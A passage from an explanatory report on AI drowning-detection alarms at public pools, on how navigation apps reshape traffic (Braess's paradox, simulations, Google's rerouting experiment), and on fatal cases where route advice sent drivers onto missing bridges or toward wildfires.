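False alarms take up little time. If a lifeguard needs 10 seconds to look at the watch, find the swimmer and see that nothing is wrong, 1,825 false alarms a year take about five hours, spread over the whole staff. The greater danger is alarm fatigue. In 2019 ukactive found many warnings in the literature about alarm fatigue and complacency, but little evidence on whether either had harmed a swimmer.

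More than one user in eight in the survey said a system had alerted them to a drowning casualty. This is puzzling, because drownings are rare and over half of all the lifeguards surveyed had less than two years' experience. At anything like the Australian rate of fatal and non-fatal drownings, very few would have had such an alert. Many of the 70 who reported one were probably thinking of swimmers who needed some help but were not close to death.

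### Documented rescues, and a death in Taipei

Australasian Leisure Management's *Anti-drowning technology on display at Stirling Leisure* (2025) calls the Inglewood rescue the first documented AI-assisted rescue at a public pool in Western Australia. The alert reached a lifeguard who had not seen the man go under, but another swimmer pulled him up first. Stirling's deputy mayor, Suzanne Migdale, said that in different circumstances the alert could have been the difference between life and death.

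That claim is reasonable for an empty lane or a quiet hour. In this case, the alert probably shortened the time until a trained person took over, which matters when someone is unconscious.

Edwards wrote that by August 2026 the systems had "reportedly already saved two lives" in Australia, but did not name the swimmers or the pools. Makers have published larger counts. ukactive cites a 2017 claim that Poseidon's systems had detected and prevented 30 drownings in public pools. The company had more than 230 installations, so most of them had apparently never prevented a drowning.

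Counts of rescues made after an alarm don't show what would have happened without it. Lifeguards at Australian pools already make thousands of rescues a year, nearly all at pools with no detection system. When a lifeguard jumps in after an alarm, they may have been about to move anyway, or another swimmer may have been seconds from reaching the person. ukactive adds that operators have no shared definition of an incident and no standard way to report one, and that much of the information comes from the systems' makers. Rescue counts also leave out drownings that a system missed.

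The Australian count is small and hard to interpret. At the national average, the 100 or so facilities adopting the systems would have one death in about five years, and Lynxight only entered the Australian market in 2023. Two lives saved since then would be more than expected even if the alarms had prevented every death. The pools that bought them may be busier than average, and two events could easily be luck. Somebody might well have reached at least one of the two swimmers in time without the alarm.

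Deaths are too rare to settle the question at 100 pools, but response times could provide more evidence. ISO 20380 requires operators to keep a log of alarms from the last 30 days, and many systems store video. For every real incident, an operator could check whether the lifeguard was already moving when the alert came and, if not, how many seconds later they responded. Researchers could also repeat Sharpe and Smith's hour-long task, giving alerts to half of the lifeguards but leaving out the alert for a few of the drownings. That would measure both how much the alerts help and how much relying on them harms performance when an alert is missing.

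A working system can also miss a drowning. OECD's *AI Drowning Detection System Fails at Taipei Sports Center, Leading to Fatality* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a death at a pool where the system was running. According to the entry, the system had not broken down, but it gave no alert because the swimmer's movements did not meet its criteria. The entry treats the missing alert as an indirect cause of the death. That is true only if an alert would have brought help in time, and if the people on duty would not have acted differently at a pool with no system.

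### How widely pools use them

Adoption is still limited. The 100 or so Australian facilities with a system are fewer than 5% of the national total. In Britain, the best indication is that 8% of lifeguards had worked with a system as of 2019. Operators told ukactive that cost was by far the biggest obstacle, followed by false alarms. Some British pools had also received complaints from parents about underwater cameras filming their children. Singapore announced in 2019 that it would equip 11 public pools by 2020 and another 17 later. Hong Kong was still planning a system for its public pools in 2026.

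Wider use of drowning alarms in public pools would reduce drowning overall only modestly. Royal Life Saving Queensland's *National Drowning Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 deaths in Australian swimming pools in the latest year, 66% of them in backyard pools, where there is no lifeguard to alert.

### Whether an alarm can take a lifeguard's place

Lifeguards are expensive and hard to recruit, so pool operators have a reason to consider using alarms for part of the job. ukactive reports that both ISO 20380 and HSG179, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for British pools, allow operators to reduce staffing or human observation if they show in a risk assessment that the pool will remain as safe as before. But ISO 20380 also describes the alarm systems as a complement to lifeguards that is "not designed to reduce lifeguard supervision".

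The German guideline permits the systems only as a support for poolside supervision. Australia's industry guideline, Royal Life Saving Australia's *SV20* (2023), has been in force since January 2024. It encourages facilities to consider installing a detection system as a backup in case lifeguards miss something, but operators must not use it in place of lifeguards' supervision.

The main argument against cutting staff is that detection is only a small part of a lifeguard's work. An alarm reacts to someone already in trouble, but lifeguards can also prevent accidents by stopping a child from running or moving a weak swimmer to shallower water, and they can pull someone out and start resuscitation. Koon and colleagues analysed 423,071 actions by ocean lifeguards and found that 54% were preventive and 1.9% were rescues, according to WIRH. The shares may differ at pools, which are safer and more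 orderly than beaches, but prevention is likely to matter in both.

Crowding is another reason for caution about replacing lifeguards with alarms. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Advancing Aquatic Safety* (2024) recommends alarms as an extra layer for busy pools and cites research in which detection was slower when there were more than 75 swimmers per lifeguard. An operator who removed a lifeguard after installing an alarm would leave each remaining lifeguard with more swimmers to watch.

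The case for allowing some reduction is that people are poor at watching water for an hour, and a camera does not get tired. For a rough estimate, suppose a lifeguard misses 22% of drownings in the first 30 seconds, as in Hunsucker and Davison's tests, and a system misses 34%, as in ukactive's tests with a lifelike dummy and swimmers present. If misses are unrelated, the lifeguard and system together would miss about 7%, compared with about 5% for two lifeguards watching the same water.

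On these figures, a lifeguard with an alarm detects far more drownings than a lifeguard alone. Complacency would cancel out this gain only if it made the lifeguard miss about 65% of drownings instead of 22%. Replacing a second lifeguard with an alarm makes detection slightly worse and leaves one fewer person to carry out the rescue. However, the lifeguard's misses and the alarm's are probably not entirely independent. Glare and crowds hide swimmers from both lifeguards and overhead cameras, so combining the two is less effective than this estimate suggests. Underwater cameras have a different view and may complement a lifeguard better.

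Alarms can reduce staffing without anyone deciding to replace a lifeguard. HSG179 requires that staff can see the whole pool, from the surface to the floor, and operators work out how many lifeguards they need by testing what is visible from each position. ukactive's 2025 guidance states that the systems are not intended to eliminate the lifeguard function where a pool must have lifeguards, but it allows a lifeguard and a system to achieve full visibility together. If a camera covers a blind spot that would otherwise need another lifeguard, the pool can pass the test with fewer people.

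A comment in the 2019 survey suggests that some pools already depended on the technology for staffing. One lifeguard wrote that nobody realised how much they relied on the system until it broke for two weeks and the pool needed more lifeguards on every shift. In its 2025 guidance, ukactive asks operators to plan for such failures, including what they will do if the pool stays open.

Some pools, often in hotels and gyms, have no lifeguard. HSG179 encourages detection technology where there is no constant poolside supervision, and the 2025 guidance also covers these pools. The alert may go to a receptionist or a gym instructor, so the guidance tells operators to consider who will respond, what skills that person needs and how the alert will reach them. A drowning that the system misses is also more dangerous there, because only other swimmers might notice it.

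In a similar debate in Australia, some councils are considering opening public pools without lifeguards at certain hours, and a few regional ones have tried schemes in which approved members let themselves in. Houston, a manager at Royal Life Saving Australia, argues that councils should do this only as a last resort. The safeguards Houston lists for any such scheme include remote monitoring, the possible use of lifeguard-assistance technology, adult-only access, a buddy system and proven skills in rescue and resuscitation. Without those skills, the person who answers the alarm is also in danger. Over 20 years, 119 people in Australia drowned while trying to rescue someone else, and most had no lifesaving qualification.

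## How traffic-aware route advice works and what it does to traffic

A navigation app changes the traffic it gives advice about, because the drivers who follow the advice are part of that traffic. One driver who leaves a jammed motorway for a side street may save ten minutes, but if a thousand drivers get the same suggestion, the side street jams as well. A drowning alarm, by contrast, does not change how many swimmers get into difficulty.

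### From phone signals to a suggested route

Route advice starts with location data from drivers' phones. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* explains that satellite positioning locates a phone precisely, and that a series of positions gives the vehicle's speed, which shows where traffic is slow. Wang reports in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (2026) that Google Maps combines these live signals with historical data, some of which comes from governments.

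The software treats the road map as a graph, in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links, each with a travel time. The classic way to find the fastest route is Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the driver's position. At each step, it picks the junction with the shortest known travel time from the driver among those it has not yet picked, and checks whether going through it gives a faster route to the neighbouring junctions. Once it picks the destination, it has found the fastest route.

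The search depends on accurate travel times, which the app has to predict for roads further along the trip. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google did this at the time. The model worked on common stretches of road, each made up of about 20 segments of 50 to 100 metres. For each stretch, it predicted the travel time for drivers entering immediately and for those entering 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes later.

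An earlier program proposed the candidate routes, and the app added up each route's travel time stretch by stretch. Suppose a driver will reach a stretch in 15 minutes. If the model predicts a crossing time of 4 minutes for someone who enters in 10 minutes and 6 minutes for someone who enters in 20, the app estimates 5 minutes. The driver will then reach the next stretch 20 minutes from now, so the app uses the 20-minute prediction there.

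The model's inputs included speeds over the previous 34 minutes, the usual speeds for that time of day and week, and the length and type of each road segment. Its graph neural network updated the numbers for each segment using those of its neighbours, so a queue on one segment could raise the estimate for the segment behind it. Google trained the model on recorded journeys, and the Los Angeles data alone contained 661 million drives along about 16,000 stretches of road.

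The table compares its typical error in New York with those of two simpler methods. The figures, in seconds per stretch, are root mean squared errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Prediction based on | Driver enters now | Driver enters in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Current speeds | 42 | 70 |
| Usual speeds for the time and day | 48 | 52 |
| Graph neural network | 37 | 47 |

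Current speeds predict traffic fairly well a few minutes ahead but poorly an hour ahead, where the usual speeds are a better predictor. The neural network uses both and predicted traffic more accurately than either alone.

Google's headline result was a cut of more than 40% in Sydney arrival times with errors above a set threshold, compared with its previous system, which applied a simple formula to each segment separately. The figure counts only those large errors, so it does not mean that arrival times became 40% more accurate overall. In a week of live trips in January 2021, the typical error for a whole trip in New York was 119 seconds with the graph neural network and 130 seconds with current speeds alone. A neural network that ignored how the segments were connected had an error of 120 seconds. Including the connections therefore reduced the error by only about a second, and most of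 the gain came from learning from past journeys.

Coverage was also limited. Google had defined about a million stretches of road, including most freeways, main roads and some popular shortcuts. It used simpler models for quieter streets, so its predictions were probably weakest on the back streets that a detour might use.

*Learning Minimally-Congested Drive Times from Sparse Open Networks* (2026) puts the average error of the most advanced travel-time models at 3% to 17%, compared with more than 20% for simple methods that ignore traffic lights, turns and delays at junctions. On a 30-minute trip, the advanced models' error would be about one to five minutes, so a detour predicted to save two minutes may well turn out slower.

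### Predicting the effect of the advice itself

An article by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a common complaint about navigation apps. After a crash, an app offers drivers a detour through a small town to save seven minutes. Many take it and jam a street that can't handle so many cars. KQED blames a lack of predictive routing, because the apps don't account for the jam that 200 diverted cars will cause.

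Google's 2021 model predicted future traffic, which answers part of this criticism. But the inputs that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues list are speeds, travel times and features of the road, not the number of drivers the app is about to send down it. The model can learn that a shortcut usually fills up at five o'clock, because past speeds reflect past advice. It has much less relevant data when a crash creates a detour that few people have used before.

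Predicting how an app's advice will affect traffic requires knowing how much each extra car slows a road. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes Google's research on "congestion functions", which estimate how speeds fall as the number of vehicles rises. Google builds these functions using location data from some of the vehicles on the road, and uses machine learning to extend them to roads where it has little data.

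Better predictions would still leave a conflict between what is best for each driver and what is best for all of them. In what traffic researchers call a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching routes alone. The system optimum is the division of drivers among routes that gives the lowest total travel time. An app that finds the fastest route for each person pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium.

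### A shortcut that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make the user equilibrium worse. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where the travel time in minutes is the number of drivers on it divided by 100, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route.

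The drivers split evenly. With 2,000 cars, a narrow road takes 20 minutes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If more drivers chose one route, it would become slower and some of them would switch back.

Now the city opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that it takes no time to cross. A driver can use the northern narrow road, cross the link and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to do this reaches the centre in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 on a wide one. So everyone uses both narrow roads, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. That is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened, but no driver can save time by returning to an old route alone, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

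The link would help slightly if only 500 drivers took it. Their trips would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 drivers' trips would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7 minutes. That is the system optimum, but it is unstable because each of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by crossing the link. To maintain it, an app would have to send seven in eight drivers on the slower route and rely on them not to check the map for a faster one.

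### When better-informed drivers lose time

Navigation apps tell drivers about roads they did not know. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, studied whether learning about more roads, like building them, can make trips longer. In their model, groups of drivers know different sets of roads, and each group uses the fastest routes it knows. The informational paradox occurs when a group learns of more roads and its members' trips get longer as a result.

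The same 4,000 drivers can illustrate this. Suppose the link has always existed but only app users know about it. App users all take it, because for them it is always faster, and everyone else splits evenly between the two old routes. The travel times in minutes are then:

| Drivers with the app | Their trip | Trip without the app | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
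| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Drivers with the app always do better than drivers without it, so everyone has a reason to install it. But drivers without the app lose time from the start, and once more than 2,500 people have it, even app users take longer than the 65 minutes everyone took before.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that only road networks of a special shape are immune to the paradox. In an immune network, either every route from start to destination includes at least one link that no other route uses, or several networks of that kind are joined end to end. Any other network can produce the paradox under some combination of travel times on its links. Few real networks have the special shape, so the researchers conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice.

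The proof shows that the paradox is possible in most cities, but not how often real roads have the harmful combination of travel times. The model also covers only whether drivers know that a road exists, while apps report live traffic too and can warn drivers that a shortcut is full. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, however, differences in what drivers know cannot make the worst case worse than in an ordinary user equilibrium. Where delays rise in a straight line with traffic, as in the example, travel takes at most a third longer in an ordinary equilibrium than in the system optimum.

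### Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome

Most evidence on the overall effect of navigation apps comes from simulation, because researchers can't switch off a city's apps to see what changes. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024; final version July 2026), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities. They estimated where people drive from GPS records of private cars and collected routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed the advice from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran each step ten times, varying which drivers followed it.

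The table gives their results for heavy traffic. Ranges reflect differences between the services.

| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of road segments used, at full adoption | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Adoption rate with the lowest CO2 emissions | 70–80% | 60–100% | 20–70% |
| Share of emissions on highways and main arteries, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |

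As more drivers followed the apps, their routes converged on fewer roads. Emissions fell at first, but in most cases the benefit then levelled off or shrank. The results were worst in Rome, where at high adoption four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no app, including Bing Maps by 9.1% and Google Maps by 2.2%. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19% to 22% when every driver used them. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the apps sent drivers onto main roads that were already busy in Rome but had room for more cars in Milan.

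TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel consumption, followed the same general pattern as the other services. A route that saves fuel for one driver can waste fuel if thousands of drivers take it.

In light traffic the apps were mostly beneficial. At full adoption they cut emissions by 2% to 5% in Florence and 7% to 11% in Milan. Results in Rome were again mixed, ranging from a 3.7% cut to a 2.4% increase.

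These results depend on what drivers would do without an app. Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that drivers roughly know the fastest route. To imitate their mistakes, the simulator multiplied the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing a route. Drivers who choose this way spread over many streets, so consistent advice is almost certain to concentrate them. Changing the upper limit to 3 or 7 gave similar results, but real drivers may differ from all three versions because many people stick to the main road they know.

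The simulation also left out live traffic, because the researchers requested routes for future dates and the services relied on typical conditions. They argue that the real effect is probably larger, because apps and drivers continually react to each other. It could also be smaller, since a live app can detect that a recommended road is filling up and send the next drivers elsewhere.

### Traffic on residential streets

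Concentration on main roads seems to contradict the usual complaint that apps send through traffic down quiet streets. In a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) combined case studies, game theory and simulations, and concluded that apps spread congestion through the network. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) presents an earlier model that shows how this can happen. In that model, with no app users, most traffic stays on the freeway even when it is slow. As app use grows, more cars leave the freeway for shortcuts on arterial roads, which handle the flow less efficiently because they have traffic lights and stop signs.

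The studies disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how people drive without apps. If those drivers stay on the freeway, an app can only spread them out, but if they use the whole network, an app gathers them on the main roads. Time of day also matters, because an app may well recommend the freeway when it is clear and side streets when it is jammed. Both findings could therefore be right for the same city.

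*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) models, in a simulation, San Francisco Bay Area traffic when drivers change route as conditions change. In the morning rush, 440 kilometres of the local roads that gained traffic were congested, which the study defines as carrying more than 75% of their capacity. Of those, 110 kilometres became congested because of the rerouting. San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont were the worst affected.

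In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) collected 90 news articles about traffic incidents caused by navigation technology and found reports of congestion, damage, pollution and accidents. News articles cover the places where something went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they do show how communities respond. Some closed streets or banned turns, and others lowered speed limits. KQED quotes Alexandre Bayen, the Berkeley professor who chaired Cabannes's thesis committee, as saying that "we're at the beginning of a war between cities and these apps", and reports that some cities put in stop signs or retimed traffic lights to make their streets a less attractive detour.

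A town has few good ways to stop apps from sending drivers through it. *POTs* (2018) calculated the effect of slowing streets in Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a busy highway. If some streets took up to 75% longer to drive, apps would keep traffic out of town until the highway slowed to 19 miles per hour. Residents' trips inside the town would also take longer. Once highway traffic stops completely, the route through town is faster however slow its streets are.

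### Time and fuel saved

Providers justify route advice by its savings for individual drivers. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation in Salt Lake City in which Google's routing cut travel time by 6.5% on average, or about two minutes on a 30-minute trip, and CO2 emissions by 1.7%. Drivers also get an arrival time they can plan around, which has some value even when they would have taken the same route anyway.

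Google Maps can also recommend a route that uses less fuel. It relies on models, developed with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, that predict the energy use of petrol, diesel, hybrid and electric vehicles. Arora and Kuznetsov give an estimate of 2.9 million tonnes of greenhouse gases avoided in the United States, about what 650,000 cars emit in a year.

Very small savings per driver can add up to a large total. In Brazil, fuel-efficient routing helped 45 million users save an estimated 2.1 million litres of fuel in September 2025, according to ESG News' *Google Expands AI Mobility Tools Across Brazil, Cutting Fuel Use and Emissions*. That is about 47 millilitres, or three tablespoons, per user for the month. The saving is still worth having because drivers give up almost nothing to get it.

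All of these figures are estimates, and adding up savings trip by trip can miss the effect on other people. In the example with 4,000 drivers, each person who takes the link saves time compared with the alternative at that moment, so the total would show a large saving even as everyone's trip got longer. The Italian simulations include the effect on other drivers, and they showed benefits in many cases and harm in some.

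### Google's experiment in ten cities

If the trouble comes from sending too many drivers the same way, an app could send some of them a different way. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) tested this in simulation with CityNav, which uses large language models to coordinate many vehicles. On New York's road network, CityNav left hotspots less crowded and spread traffic more evenly than Dijkstra's algorithm, which gave each driver the shortest path.

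Google has since tested a simpler version on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. In each city, Google picked about 100 often-congested road segments. On treatment days, Google Maps treated those segments as slower or less desirable than they were, so drivers got a different route if one with a similar travel time was available. On control days, it worked as usual. Google switched the whole city between the two from day to day so that it could measure the effect on all traffic, including drivers without the app.

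Fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed got a different route. On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2% and fuel consumption fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads around the edge of the city, each taking a small share.

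A speed increase of 0.35% saves a single driver about six seconds on a half-hour drive, which is too little to notice. But Google changed very few trips, and only to routes with similar travel times, so it did not ask drivers to give up anything like the 22.5 minutes in the example. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the change could cut emissions by thousands of tonnes per city each year.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that an app can reduce congestion by changing its advice, because it compares real traffic with and without the change. But it comes from the company that makes the app, and other researchers would find it hard to repeat without Google's data. Because it alternated days, it also can't measure slow changes in behavior. If the busy roads stayed faster for years, some people might drive more or return to those roads, which would undo part of the gain. The experiment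 also didn't compare a city with Google Maps to one without it, so it doesn't show how much congestion the normal advice causes or prevents.

### What a driver can refuse

Route advice has good human oversight when judged one trip at a time. The driver sees the suggestion, can compare it with the road ahead and can ignore it. A driver who knows that a junction always jams on match days can override the app and will probably be right.

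None of this works for the collective effect. Suppose one of the 4,000 drivers realises that the link is slowing everyone down and goes back to the old northern route. That driver's trip takes 85 minutes instead of 80. Each of the other 3,999 saves 0.6 seconds, which none of them will notice, but together they save 40 minutes, far more than the driver loses. The driver sees only the extra five minutes and would reasonably conclude that the app had been right.

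City officials can see the problem better. They can count the cars on a street, but they don't know which ones an app sent there or what would have happened otherwise. Cornacchia and colleagues propose that cities use simulations like theirs to estimate traffic without the apps, for example around schools and hospitals, and then ask the providers for specific changes. A city would still need the provider's agreement.

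The provider has the traffic data and sets the rules for choosing routes. In the ten-city experiment, Google decided which roads to relieve and which would take the extra cars. Arora and Kreidieh do not mention whether Google told the drivers. The drivers could still have turned down the new route, but they would have needed to know that it served a purpose other than getting them there fastest to do so for a good reason.

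## When route advice sends drivers into danger

Bad route advice usually delays a driver by a few minutes. Occasionally it leads to a road that is damaged or close to a fire, and the driver finds out only on the way.

### A bridge missing for nine years

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party near Hickory, North Carolina. It was raining, and he did not know the neighbourhood. His Jeep went off the broken edge of a bridge and fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, where he drowned. A year later his family sued Google for negligence, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*. They say Google Maps directed him over the bridge and showed it as an ordinary road.

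A storm had washed out the bridge in July 2013, and nobody had repaired it. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs. The bridge had barriers in 2014, according to WSOC-TV (2022), but vandals had reportedly damaged them and someone had removed them.

The road was private and outside the city limits, so neither the city nor the state maintained it. The developer's company had dissolved. Six years before the crash, WCNC Charlotte (2016) reported that no one would accept responsibility for the repair. The lawsuit also names several companies that the family holds responsible for the bridge and the land around it.

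Google could at least have corrected the map. In September 2020 a Hickory resident used the "Suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that the app was sending drivers over the missing bridge, and she reported it again that November. The lawsuit includes emails in which Google confirmed that it had received her reports and was reviewing them. The family says Google did nothing more. The week the family sued, the news site SFGATE found that Google Maps was still recommending the bridge. The error seemed to be gone by 5 p.m. that day, according to SFGATE's article, which Hiru News republished.

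Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. There appears to be no public report of a verdict or settlement, so most of this remains allegation. The family says only that it believes Paxson was using Google Maps that night. When WSOC-TV covered the case, divers had searched the water for his phone and planned to search again.

### An unfinished bridge in Uttar Pradesh

On 24 November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding in northern India died when their car went off an unfinished bridge over the Ramganga river. Floods had reportedly brought down part of it earlier that year. The BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* reported that local people knew to avoid the bridge, but the men came from elsewhere, and there were no barricades or signs. Police said the navigation app showed the route as usable, according to The Independent's *India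 investigates Google Maps after car plunges off broken bridge*.

The Independent puts the accident at around 10 a.m., while Deccan Herald says it happened early on Sunday. The difference matters because a driver in full daylight is much more likely to see that the road ends.

Police opened a culpable homicide case against four engineers from the state's Public Works Department and a Google Maps official. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) lists Google's regional manager among the accused, but India TV (2024) reported that police were investigating the manager and had not yet added a name to the case file. Officials then sent the investigation report to the state government, and no later step in the case seems to be public.

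Within days, the department had walled off the entrance and put up signs, and Google had removed the route. The department could have acted months earlier, because the bridge was its own project. It is less clear than in Hickory that Google could have acted earlier, because none of these reports mentions anyone who had warned it about the bridge.

### Los Angeles, December 2017

On 6 December 2017, the Skirball fire closed part of Interstate 405, the main freeway through the hills of western Los Angeles, and thousands of drivers looked for another way. One, a USA Today reporter, asked Waze for directions to the Getty Center museum. The app suggested back streets through Bel Air that led towards the fire, and its map showed no closure. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) reports that a police officer at the junction was stopping cars.

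Koretz (2017), a city councilmember, explained in a motion to the council that the roads still open had filled up, so the apps recommended streets inside the evacuation area, where the data showed no traffic. Such advice can also harm people who have never used a navigation app. Koretz told reporters that the diverted cars had blocked streets that residents needed to get out and fire engines needed to get in, according to the Orange County Register.

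In Los Angeles, a police sergeant told CNET for *California wildfires* (2017) that officers were posted at key junctions to keep drivers away from the flames. Nobody was posted to stop drivers in the two bridge cases. None of these reports mentions a driver who was hurt after following an app's directions.

The city had information that the navigation apps lacked, but it was slow to pass it on. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that officers' reports went through several checks before the transport department sent them to Waze, and that the department did not work with Google Maps at all. KPCC adds that the apps may never have received the borders of the evacuation zone. Waze said it would normally have marked such streets as closed within an hour or two, but the fires moved too fast. By the next day it had marked about 150 stretches of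 road, according to Carrier Management (2017).

Drivers could not always supply the missing information themselves. One who tried to report that the 405 was closed complained that Waze would not accept the report from outside the area. Such a rule presumably keeps out false reports, but in an evacuation many of the people who know about a closure have already left.

### What 158 news reports can show

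Nobody keeps an official count of such incidents. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, asked two police departments and two American safety agencies for one and found none, so they searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010. They found 408 articles on the subject. After they removed opinion columns and repeat accounts of the same event, 158 incidents remained. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science first classified the same 40 articles separately, and their answers agreed well. They then classified each incident by cause, type and seriousness.

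Single-vehicle crashes were the most common type of incident, followed by drivers getting stranded. In more than 24% of incidents, the map lacked information about the road, such as its surface or current condition. The same was true for both bridges. Incidents in which the device distracted the driver tended to be more serious, though this could be partly an effect of reporting, since police and journalists look harder for a cause when someone has died.

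These figures can't be turned into a rate because they leave out incidents that no newspaper covered and the number of trips people made with navigation. Journalists are also more likely to write about a tourist who drives into the Atlantic than about a van stuck on a farm track, so the mix of incidents may be unrepresentative. The study also doesn't compare these drivers with those who used paper maps or road signs, some of whom also got lost or drove into rivers. Navigation apps may prevent more accidents than they cause.

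### Why an empty road looks fast

Route apps measure traffic through drivers' phones. A closed road looks the same as a quiet one in this data because neither has phones on it. Unless someone has recorded the closure, the software treats the road as open and expects traffic to flow freely. If a disaster then jams the roads nearby, the closed road looks even better by comparison.

The Paxson family argues that Google should have noticed that nobody had driven over the bridge since 2013. A simple calculation supports them. If ten phones a day normally cross a street at random times, there is about a 66% chance that none crosses in a given hour, so one empty hour is only weak evidence of a closure, but the chance of an empty week is practically zero. Real location data are messier, because a phone's position can be several metres out and some drivers go up to the edge and turn round, but nine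 years without a crossing should still have been detectable. The same method would not reliably detect that the police had closed a quiet street an hour ago, so during a fire an app depends on the authorities or other drivers to report closures.

Reports from the public go through a queue. Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee who now runs a mapping company, told the BBC that Google gives priority to complaints about heavy traffic and to notices from authorities, because it does not have enough staff for the millions of other reports. Someone then checks the reported change against satellite pictures, street-level photographs and government notices. A report about a closed bridge probably waits a long time, because the closure leaves the road with no traffic.

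Google can't close a road every time one person asks, because residents who want less traffic on their street would soon learn to report a closure. But wrongly avoiding a road for a few days while someone checks it delays each driver by a few minutes, which is far less harmful than sending drivers towards a missing bridge. In Hickory there was a second way out of the neighbourhood. An app could therefore route drivers around any bridge that a user reports as missing until it has checked the report, and apply a stricter test to reports of ordinary closures.

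### Seconds to notice

A driver approaching a gap in the road has very little time to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 35 miles per hour on a wet road at night, and the driver can see 50 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in 3.2 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and fairly hard braking, it stops after about 48 metres. A half-second glance at a phone adds 8 metres, so the car goes over the edge. A gap is also harder to see than an obstacle because it doesn't reflect the headlights.

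Road signs do not always stop drivers from going the wrong way. On 20 November 2023, Amal Ahmed drove up an exit slip road in Little Brickhill, England, and travelled the wrong way along the A5 until she hit Tracey Haybittle's car. Both women died. The slip road had "No Entry" painted on the surface and a red sign on each side. Ahmed appeared to have been using satellite navigation, and police enquiries suggested that spoken directions might be confusing drivers at this junction. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, added further measures there, but drivers kept making the same mistake.

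Google (2024) told the coroner that it was not clear whether Google Maps was involved, but that it planned to change the timing of its directions and add a new prompt, "after the overpass, turn right". In a case like this, the advice can be dangerous even if the map is correct, because the app announces "turn right" a few seconds before the intended turn.

There is some evidence that navigation makes drivers notice less. Lin and colleagues describe a simulator study in which map displays distracted people from driving. In another study, drivers preferred spoken directions combined with a map, but the combination did not significantly reduce distraction. A third study observed people in their cars and found that drivers who used navigation were less engaged with their surroundings. None of these studies measured how often drivers overlook a closed road. That error would be a form of automation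 bias, in which the driver takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the road is safe.

Relying on GPS may also weaken drivers' own navigation skills. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and those who had used GPS more in between had declined more steeply. Heavy users did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which makes it less likely that they used GPS because they were bad at finding their way. But 13 people is a very small group, and the researchers did not assign them to use GPS or go without it.

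Better spatial memory probably would not have saved Paxson either, because he had never been to that house before. Navigation skill helps mostly on roads a driver has seen, and people rely on an app most on unfamiliar roads.

### Driver, road owner or app maker

App makers tell drivers to rely on their own judgement. Nair argues that navigation apps can't be held responsible for accidents, because their terms of service warn that real conditions may differ from the map. He adds that no company can keep up with every change to every road in the world. Google similarly told the English coroner in a letter that users "must always obey road signs and traffic signals".

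This is fair when there is a sign, but the drivers at the two bridges had none to obey. Lin and colleagues also point out that many devices show a general warning to pay attention when they start up, and that such warnings are known to be ineffective. Because the same warning appears on every trip, drivers can't use it to recognize a dangerous one.

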